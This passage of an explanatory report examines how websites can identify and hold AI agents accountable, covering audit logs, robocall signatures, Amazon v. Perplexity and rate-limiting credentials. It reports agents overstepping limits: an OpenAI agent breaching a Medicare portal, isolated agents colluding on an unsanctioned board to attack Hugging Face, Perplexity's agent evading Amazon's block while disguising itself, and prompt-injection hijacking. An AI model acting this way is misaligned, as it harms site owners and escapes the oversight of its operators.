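  "type": "delegation",
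  "trace_id": "trip-7031",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "https://trips.example/planner" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "https://courier.example/bot" },
  "scope": ["book-room"],
  "constraints": { "max_total": "300.00", "currency": "EUR" }
}
```

If this record has a limit of €300, the planner passed the instruction on correctly and Courier's agent exceeded it. If it has a limit of €900, the planner made the mistake.

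An auditing service independent of the agents signs the records and registers them in a transparency log to stop Courier or the planner from rewriting them after the complaint arrives. The conversation can be stored elsewhere, with only a hash of each record in the log. The hotel's record is especially important because it shows the request as the hotel received it, not as the agent reported it.

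Kühlewind and Birkholz admit that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. The shared identifier could also let the companies involved track the user, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting it so that only the auditor can read it or, where nobody needs to connect the records, using a different identifier for each service.

None of this is a standard yet. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session aimed at forming a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their draft in September, and the AUDIT session took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of specific solutions. It set aside ten minutes for the architecture, including how auditing differs from ordinary logging,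 and fifteen for use cases from consumers, company cloud systems, and audio and text conversations. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of what a working group should cover.

### From a domain to a company that has to pay

Even if the hotel can prove that the order came from courier.example, it still has to find the company. Whether it can depends on which register or credential Courier used, and on whether anyone checked the legal name. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes adding a biometric check of the operator and a cryptographic proof of the program that ran. The proof could show that Courier hadn't swapped its software, but it wouldn't establish who should pay for the suite.

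Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether somebody validly granted its authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "legal attribution gap". For example, a login service can issue a technically valid token to an employee's agent even though the employee had no right to book anything on the company's behalf.

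Existing law fills part of the gap. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Courier would be unwise to try the same defence. But several parties can share responsibility for an agent. Chan and colleagues mention the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its actions and the company that employs them both.

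The hotel and Courier could settle much of this by contract. The hotel might accept bookings from agents only if the operator agrees to pay whenever its agent exceeds a user's limit. Courier would have to agree before the booking, and someone at the hotel would have to know which company agreed. This doesn't require the new legal infrastructure that Blycha and colleagues propose, which would register agents as legal objects tied to identified people or companies.

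A stricter alternative is to make whoever deploys an agent liable for all the harm it causes, regardless of fault. Blycha and colleagues describe this as an open legal question and warn that companies might avoid agents altogether if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Under such a rule, the hotel would not have to argue about fault, but it would still have to find Courier.

### The price of a new name

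An operator that has no intention of paying can abandon its domain and register another. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem with a game between strangers on the internet. In every round, the players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. A player's score depends on both decisions:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
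|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name. After each round, some players leave and others join. A player who takes a new name looks exactly like someone who has just joined.

If names are permanent, everybody can cooperate by treating newcomers well and punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. This stops working if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated well as a newcomer in the next round, earning 2 points a round instead of 1.

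Players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers, who accept it for a while to earn a good reputation. Suppose a player with a good reputation cheats another established player. The cheater gains one extra point, then changes names and scores −1 in the next round instead of 1, a loss of two points. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, the cheater has a 90% chance of playing the next round, so the expected loss is 1.8 points, which is more than the one point gained.

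Honest newcomers get the same poor treatment. Distrusting newcomers only after someone has cheated would be gentler, but one troublemaker or a single mistake could then disrupt cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than treating all newcomers poorly at first. Distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when anyone can freely take a new name.

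The same calculation works for hotels. Suppose quickrooms.example collects money from travellers in advance and pays the hotels after the stay. It normally earns €15 per booking. It can also keep the €900 for a suite, abandon its name and buy a new domain for €10. Hotels can respond by paying newcomers no commission on their first bookings, so a good record is worth the commission that a newcomer has to give up. The operator comes out ahead if

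gain from cheating > cost of the new name + value of the lost reputation

| Hotels' rule | Gain | New domain | Lost reputation | Profit from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers get the usual terms | €900 | €10 | €0 | €890 |
| No commission on the first 50 bookings | €900 | €10 | €750 | €140 |
| No commission on the first 100 bookings | €900 | €10 | €1,500 | −€610 |
| No commission on the first 50, and no agent may owe more than €300 | €300 | €10 | €750 | −€460 |

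The limit on debt achieves nearly as much as doubling the newcomer period, and it burdens honest newcomers less. If hotels required payment in advance, quickrooms.example could not keep money it owed them, and its identity would hardly matter.

These figures assume that all hotels learn about the unpaid suite before the next booking, as the players in Friedman and Resnick's game would. Software can book much faster than hotels exchange complaints. If quickrooms.example takes suites at 40 hotels on the same morning and pays for none, it gains €36,000 and loses one name. Even after 100 bookings without commission, the profit is €34,490. The €300 limit would help only if it applied to the operator's total debt across all the hotels, which would require them to share their records.

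A legal claim can make cheating unprofitable if the hotel can find the operator. Suppose a successful claim costs the operator €1,500, including legal fees. With a 10% chance of success, the expected cost is €150, and cheating is still profitable on the usual terms. If a verified company name raises the chance to 80%, the expected cost is €1,200 and cheating loses money, even if honest newcomers pay no dues. But this works only if the company has something to lose. A fraudster can set up a new company for each scheme and empty its bank account before a claim succeeds, so the company name works as a pseudonym that costs slightly more to replace.

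Friedman and Resnick consider two other remedies. One is an entry fee for each name, which would make names costly to abandon but exclude people who gain little from taking part, such as someone whose home-made agent books two rooms a year. The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer checks each applicant's identity and grants only one identifier for a given setting, such as a group of hotels, without telling the hotels the applicant's name. If one hotel reported an operator, that operator could not return to the others under a new name.

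This remedy is attractive because it separates reputation from real names. But the issuer must be able to recognise a returning applicant, which is harder with companies than with people. The remedy also only excludes cheats, so to recover the €900, the hotel would still need someone to disclose the operator's name.

### Honest operators and the rest

Critics of identity declarations object that most operators who declare themselves would have answered a complaint anyway. Someone who plans to steal from hotels will send an ordinary browser's name or buy a new domain. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by assuming that attackers can register valid identities and copy AI models at negligible cost. It lists an owner who denies responsibility for an agent as a separate threat. Part of the paper's answer is to tie collateral to an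 agent's actions in advance, so that there is something to take if the owner disappears.

The objection is right about deliberate fraud but weaker for disputes like the one over the suite, where a real company's agent may have made an honest mistake. A declaration helps there because Courier wants to protect its reputation and keep its customers. The objection also assumes that declaring is voluntary. American telephone companies have tried a compulsory system, with mixed results.

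### Robocalls with valid signatures

Chan and colleagues suggest tagging an agent's internet phone calls with the identity of the person who controls the agent, to make scams easier to trace. The US telephone system already does something similar for callers in general, using a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal by the FCC, the federal communications regulator, explains how it works. The telephone company that puts a call on the network signs the caller's number, its own name and a grade. Grade A means that the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. Grade B means that it knows only the customer, and grade C that it knows neither. The company that delivers the call checks the signature.

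Telephone companies must sign calls on their internet-based networks, with some exemptions. To sign them, each company needs a token from a central administrator and a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities. An industry body sets the conditions for granting and revoking both. These rules are much stricter than those of Web Bot Auth, which lets anyone with a domain publish a key.

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) covers calls received by hundreds of telephone companies that use its software. Of those calls, 54.8% arrived with a signature, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. The last column below is calculated from the report's percentages.

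| Grade | Share of all calls | Robocalls within the grade | Robocalls per 10,000 calls of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 54 |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 22 |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 62 |
| All calls, signed or not | 100% | 3.2% | 320 |

So at least 138 of every 320 robocalls, or 43%, had a signature. The number may be higher, because the three grades add up to only 47.5% of calls and TransNexus doesn't account for the other signed calls. TransNexus sells robocall protection. Some robocalls are legal, such as pharmacy reminders.

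The grades are of some use to the recipient, since a call with grade A was half as likely to be a robocall as the average call, and about a fifth as likely as one with grade C. But the telephone company chooses the grade, and the caller is its paying customer. TransNexus found that the ten authorised companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave grade A to 71% of those signed calls in August. In July they had given it to almost all of them, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026).

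According to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, when the FCC asked for comments on how well STIR/SHAKEN worked, five respondents also complained about undeserved A grades, and eight pointed out that calls also pass through older networks that don't support the signatures. The FCC (2025) said in December that robocallers had got around the protections by using the growing number of internet telephone companies with access to phone numbers.

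The signatures have been more useful for finding the company that let a call in. Investigators use them to trace suspicious calls back to their source, and the industry can stop a company from signing. The *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), from STI-GA, which sets the policies, reports that many authorised companies left the system in 2025 and many joined, following FCC enforcement and other orders. In May 2026 the FCC wrote that its measures are "only as effective as the voice service providers that implement them", and proposed stricter standards for the grades and more pressure on telephone companies to check whose calls they carry.

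Courier is in much the same position as a telephone company. It signs requests for thousands of users, says they authorised the bookings, and earns money from them. If hotels could make Courier pay for false assurances, or remove it from a list it needs to be on, it would have a reason to check its users. Without such a penalty, the hotel would be relying on Courier's good intentions.

### Whether a declaration would have shortened two investigations

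In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). If the agent had signed its requests, the portal's log would have contained OpenAI's domain, and an administrator could have contacted the company in June.

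That would have saved up to three months, but only if someone at the portal had noticed something unusual and read the log. A signature shows who sent a request, but it doesn't show that the request was part of a break-in. If OpenAI knew about the breach before September, a duty to report it promptly would have eliminated that part of the delay, whether or not the agent had signed its requests.

A declaration would probably have helped less in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had no reason to give isolated agents a way to identify themselves to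 outside websites. Even an agent whose browser signs every request can write a script that sends unsigned ones.

OpenAI could have closed that loophole by sending all outgoing traffic through a server that signed it and that no agent could bypass. Hugging Face would then have known at once whom to call. But with that much control over its agents' connections, OpenAI could also have blocked the requests before they reached Hugging Face.

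## Deciding how to treat agents that do not identify themselves

Most agents still visit websites without a verifiable identity declaration. A site that wants to keep them out has to recognise them first, and may go to court if they keep coming. Amazon tried both against Perplexity, in the first case where a US federal appeals court applied anti-hacking law to an AI agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

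Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can find a product on Amazon and buy it through the user's account. Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* adds that agents must not imitate human behaviour or bypass CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots), and must answer truthfully when a site asks whether they are human.

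Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that Perplexity declined to send a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Comet sent Chrome's string instead. On 19 August 2025 Amazon set up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November.

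Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss. On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. She thought Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had. She refused Perplexity's request for a $1 billion bond to cover its possible losses, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. But the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused the ban before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

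On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers reply with an instruction, such as which button to click.
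4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The judges considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced, and concluded that the user accesses Amazon with its help. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

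An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, had the opposite result. Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and the court held it liable under the CFAA although its users had agreed to the access. The judges in the later case distinguished *Power Ventures* because the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

At the hearing in June, the judges had tried other ways to describe Comet. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity the key and that Perplexity was then entering Amazon's computers, according to Stockopedia. Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity's servers, so the user couldn't be the only one accessing the store.

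Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote the anonymous rival to Web Bot Auth, runs the blog Educated Guesswork. Its post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* has a good answer to the lawyer. Perplexity could ship a smaller AI model that runs entirely on the user's computer. The shopping would then continue without a connection to Perplexity, and Amazon would object just as much. But the post also has an example that counts against the court's test. A company could relay its own requests through the browser on someone's computer. The traffic would come from the user's machine, though the user hadn't asked for any of it. So the route a request takes doesn't always show who is responsible for it.

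Amazon also failed to convince the court that it needed urgent protection. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the judges found only weak, abstract evidence that the Assistant might choose a worse price or product, and were not persuaded by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns. On 18 August Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for potentially destructive agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

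### What Amazon can still try

The ruling covers only Amazon's chances of winning under the two anti-hacking laws, on the evidence so far. It doesn't settle whether an agent has to identify itself. In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

A contract claim can succeed where an anti-hacking claim fails. The company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with it on the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law. According to Ropes & Gray, a lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

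Amazon's customers accept its terms when they use the store, so its most obvious contract claim is against them, but few shops want to sue their customers. Eric Goldman, a law professor, raises this problem in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. If Perplexity isn't responsible, its users may be. WSGR Data Advisor lists claims Amazon might bring against Perplexity itself, including trespass to chattels (interference with property, here Amazon's servers) and interference with Amazon's contracts.

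Amazon has since moved towards contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, and telling customers who sent it to the store that an unauthorised agent violated the terms they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. About three weeks later, Meta appears to have started signing some of Muse's requests, which would help Amazon recognise them but wouldn't oblige Amazon to let them in.

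The ruling also gives less protection to agents that run on an operator's servers. Cooley and Ropes & Gray warn that the result might differ if a company's servers contact the website directly, which is how ChatGPT's cloud browser and Google-Agent work. Courier's agent does the same, so Courier can't assume that the court would treat the user as the one accessing hotel.example.

The agents that sites can most easily identify carry greater legal risk, so operators have an unfortunate incentive to make their agents harder to identify. WSGR Data Advisor advises operators to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. An operator that follows this advice will move its agent to users' computers. It then can't publish a useful list of IP addresses or safely store a shared signing key, because any user could extract the key.

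### The case for making agents declare themselves

Amazon wants agents to operate openly and to stay away when a business doesn't want them. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps and travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines.

The best argument for openness is security. An agent that is logged in to an account can see private details and spend money, and hidden text on a web page can hijack it. Suppose researchers discover that a malicious page can make Perplexity's Assistant buy things. If the Assistant's requests had a label, Amazon could ask customers who use it to confirm each purchase until Perplexity fixed the problem. Without a label, Amazon has to either do nothing or inconvenience everyone who appears to use Chrome.

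Educated Guesswork objects that ordinary browsers also have serious security flaws, and shops don't sue the browser makers. But the post concedes that a working browser attack is too valuable to waste on stealing a tablet from Amazon, whereas a cheap prompt injection attack might be worth using for petty theft.

Cost is another reason to want a label. A hotel pays for its servers whether or not a visitor books, and pays staff to deal with disputed bookings. If it can't separate agents from people, it can't tell whether agents bring in more money than they cost. It also can't offer them a cheaper way to get the same information, such as a price feed made for software.

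The owner's right to set terms also matters. Goldman notes that Amazon clearly told Perplexity to stay out, and asks why the law shouldn't support that. Server owners need some power to refuse visitors so they can stop attacks, but he expects them to claim more than they need.

Amazon's complaint that Comet spoils its personalised shopping experience is weaker, because customers who use Comet have chosen to shop that way. Amazon also has a financial reason to object, since it sells places in its search results and an agent can ignore them.

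### The case for the user's own tool

Five organisations, including the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and Firefox maker Mozilla, supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute also supported Perplexity in their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

EFF's brief treats Comet as software that a person uses to visit a website, like any other browser. If Amazon could hold Comet's maker liable for software Amazon disliked, other sites could use the same power against password managers or the screen readers that blind people rely on. In 2020 Facebook threatened the developers of the Friendly browser with anti-hacking laws because their product changed how Facebook looked. Educated Guesswork adds the example of a site that could ban ad blockers in its terms,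 then sue a browser maker for not announcing that its browser had one.

Browser makers have good reason to fear identifying their browsers by name. Chrome's User-Agent string still contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" because many sites gave full features only to browsers they recognised. Vivaldi and Brave, two smaller browsers, mostly send Chrome's string for the same reason. Given this history, Comet's use of Chrome's string looks less like fraud.

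However, compatibility doesn't explain why Perplexity didn't identify the Assistant. It could have kept Chrome's string and added a word at the end, as Microsoft does for its Edge browser, and sites that look for "Chrome" would still have found it. Perplexity had more reason to fear that Amazon would use the extra word to block the Assistant than that the word would break compatibility.

That fear was reasonable. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports critics' concern that rules for agents could protect Amazon from competition. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Both companies sign at least some of their agents' requests. If Amazon blocks those agents too, identifying itself honestly won't get an agent access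 to Amazon's store.

Some research, like the Consumer Reports price checks in Gillmor's example, also depends on visitors that look ordinary. EFF's brief cites ProPublica journalists who used software to simulate a shopper without a Prime membership and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. It also cites a study in which researchers sent automated enquiries to Airbnb hosts. Guests with distinctively African American names were 16% less likely to be accepted than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

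A duty to declare is easier to justify for an agent that spends money through a customer's account than for one that reads public pages. Even for purchases, the duty would be fairer if sites had to give a reason, such as fraud or excessive traffic, for refusing a declared agent. Otherwise a shop could demand declarations and then use them to shut out competitors.

### Whether signing creates gatekeepers

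Signing programmes raise a similar worry about the companies that check signatures. Few hotels will write their own software to check them. If most hotels leave this to Cloudflare or a handful of other networks, those networks will largely decide which agents can use the web. Cloudflare already requires operators to register before it counts their requests as verified, and it alone decides whom to remove from its list. It also rents out browsers for agents, so some of the operators it judges are its competitors. Daniel Gillmor warned the IETF about this kind of "fast lane" for well-resourced companies.

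The usual reply is that the protocol is open. Courier can publish a key on its own domain without asking Cloudflare, and hotel.example can check the signature without hiring anyone. SeatGeek's plugin shows that a company can do this itself. A network's customers can also set their own rules and admit agents the network hasn't approved.

This reply describes the protocol correctly but is less convincing about how most sites will use it. A hotel that never changes its network's default settings has in effect let the network choose. Courier might have to register with a dozen networks, which is tedious for a company and unrealistic for someone who runs a home-made agent twice a year. Networks could reduce this problem by accepting any valid signature as proof of the domain, without prior registration, and using their lists only to judge behaviour. They could also tell operators why they were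 rejected, which Cloudflare's dashboard currently doesn't do.

### Limiting agents without naming them

A site that only wants to stop one visitor from making thousands of requests may not need to know who the visitor is. It can use anonymous credentials, which let a client prove that it is within a limit without revealing its identity. An issuer that knows the client, such as a login service, gives it a fixed number of tokens, and the client spends one with each request. The site can check that a token is genuine, but the tokens don't show which client spent them, even if the site and the issuer compare records. Privacy Pass, a set of IETF standards published in 2024, works this way.

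One version uses a blind signature, which lets the issuer sign a number without seeing it. In an example with numbers far too small to be secure, the issuer publishes 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. After each multiplication, everyone divides the result by 55 and keeps only the remainder.

1. The agent chooses 8 as its token and 7 as a secret blinding number. It calculates 8 × 7³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 49, and sends 49 to the issuer.
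2. The issuer checks that this client still has tokens left today. It raises 49 to the power of 27, gets a remainder of 14 and sends that back.
3. The agent divides 14 by 7 and gets 2, which is the issuer's signature on the token 8.
4. The agent gives the hotel 8 and 2. The hotel calculates 2³ = 8, which matches the token, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw 49 and 14, and the hotel saw 8 and 2. The issuer can't link the two pairs, because any other token could also have produced 49 with a different blinding number. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can find the secret number from the public ones.

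If login.example issues 20 tokens per account each day and the hotel rejects any token it has seen before, no account can make more than 20 requests a day. Two newer designs are more flexible. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials give the agent one credential that it can present a fixed number of times at each site. If it goes over the limit, it has to repeat a value the site has already seen. Anonymous Credit Tokens give the agent a balance, and a site can return credits after a visit or keep them. A misbehaving agent would run out of credit without the site ever learning its name.

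The limit applies per account, so someone who wants to make 86,400 requests a day, one per second, would need 4,320 accounts with 20 tokens each. If fake accounts cost €0.10 each, that comes to €432. Checking a passport for each account would make the attack much harder, but it would also make it much harder for honest people without a passport to get an account. Clients can also sell tokens they don't need.

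Token issuers could also become gatekeepers, since each site has to decide whose tokens to accept. If hotels accept tokens only from two large technology companies, people without an account at either will have trouble using an agent.

The hotel also can't build a record that connects this week's visit with last week's eleven good bookings. If the guest for the €900 suite never arrives, the hotel can't use the token to find anyone who could pay. Anonymous credentials therefore work well for reading prices, where volume is the main concern, but poorly for bookings without payment in advance.

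### What disclosure laws require

Two well-known laws on disclosing AI seem relevant, but neither clearly requires an agent to identify itself to a website's software.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If Courier's agent chats with the hotel's receptionist about a late arrival, the receptionist must be able to tell that it is an AI. The duty doesn't appear to apply when the agent sends a booking form to the hotel's server, because it isn't interacting directly with a person.

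California's bot law took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An agent that sends Chrome's User-Agent string and books a room at the advertised price hides that it is software, but it doesn't obviously deceive the hotel about what it is ordering.

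Even where these laws apply, they require disclosure that the agent is an AI, not who operates it. An agent that tells a hotel receptionist "I am an AI assistant" may satisfy Article 50, but the hotel still doesn't know whom to call if something goes wrong. For now, a site that wants to know which company runs an agent has to require this in its own terms.

### What a missing signature tells the hotel

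The Web Bot Auth draft tells sites that a missing signature is evidence of nothing. Whether that is true depends on who signs. Suppose hotel.example gets 10,000 visits in a week:

| Visitors | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 9,000 |
| Honest agents | 80 | 720 |
| Abusive agents | 0 | 200 |

Abusive agents make 2% of all visits to the hotel's site and 2.02% of unsigned visits. A missing signature is therefore almost no evidence that a visitor is abusive, so the draft's rule is sound. A hotel that blocked all unsigned visitors would turn away 9,000 people to stop 200 abusive agents.

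The rule is less reliable when the hotel already knows that a visitor is software. In this example, 20% of all agents are abusive, compared with about 22% of unsigned ones, so the difference is still small. But if 720 of the 800 honest agents signed their requests, 200 of the 280 unsigned agents, or 71%, would be abusive. The rule may therefore become outdated for traffic that is clearly automated, but not for visitors who look like people, because people will keep browsing without signatures.

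A missing signature is also stronger evidence of impersonation when the visitor claims to be from an operator that always signs. If Courier has announced that it signs every request, an unsigned request claiming to be from "CourierBot" is probably from an impostor. The same inference doesn't hold for Google-Agent, because Google signs only some of its requests.

### A policy for hotel.example

The hotel can't reliably tell an undeclared agent from a guest, so it needs a policy that works for either. It can make each decision in three steps.

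1. **Look at the action.** The hotel asks how much harm the request could do if the wrong party sent it. Reading prices does little harm, while changing the email address on a guest's account could let a thief take it over.
2. **Check the evidence.** A valid signature identifies the operator's domain, and a token from a login service can show what the user permitted. If the signature is invalid, the hotel refuses the request and returns an error that explains why, since an honest operator may simply have a wrong clock. If the operator's key directory is down, the hotel treats the request as though it had no signature.
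3. **Apply the limit.** The hotel looks up the limit for that action and that evidence.

The limits might look like this:

| Action requested | No usable evidence | Verified operator | Verified operator and user's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read room prices | 60 pages an hour | 600 pages an hour | 600 pages an hour |
| Hold a room without paying | One room for 15 minutes | Five rooms for an hour | Five rooms for an hour |
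| Book a refundable room | Payment by card | Payment by card | Payment by card, up to the permitted price |
| Book a non-refundable room | Payment by card, and the guest confirms | Payment by card, and the guest confirms | Payment by card, up to the permitted price |
| Change account details | The guest confirms | The guest confirms | The guest confirms |

An anonymous credential could raise an agent's limit for reading prices, but not its other limits. The requirements for booking a non-refundable room are the same even when the operator is verified, because a signature from Courier doesn't show that the user wanted one. The guest must confirm account changes whatever evidence the agent presents, because a hijacked agent can present genuine evidence.

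Suppose a visitor that appears to be using Chrome asks for the €900 non-refundable suite. The hotel holds the suite for 15 minutes and sends a confirmation link to the email address in the guest's account. A human visitor spends a few seconds clicking it. If the visitor is an agent that misunderstood its user's €300 budget, the user sees the price and can cancel. If the visitor is a thief using a stolen card and a new account, the link goes to the thief, so the hotel needs the card's bank to ask the cardholder for approval.

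Like Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* briefing, this policy relies mainly on the hotel's own limits. The hotel should also send the receipt that the briefing recommends, because a guest may notice a wrong booking even when it was within every limit. The IETF draft explains what a signature proves and leaves the hotel to decide what to allow.

The policy also avoids shutting out guests who use password managers or screen readers. These tools can fill in forms much as an agent does, so a hotel that used bot detection software to block every sign of automation would block some of these guests too.

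Confirmation has a cost, because some guests give up when a site asks for another step. It is worth requiring if

share of unauthorised bookings × loss from each > share of honest guests who give up × profit from each

Suppose one booking in 200 is unauthorised, and 2% of honest guests give up when the hotel asks them to confirm. An unauthorised booking of the €900 suite costs the hotel the full price once the card company reverses the payment, and an honest one earns €180. Confirmation then prevents an average loss of €4.50 per booking and costs €3.60 in lost earnings, so it is just worth requiring. For a €100 refundable room, an unauthorised booking costs €15 and an honest one earns €20, so confirmation prevents a loss of about €0.08 and costs €0.40. The hotel should let guests and agents book that room without confirming.
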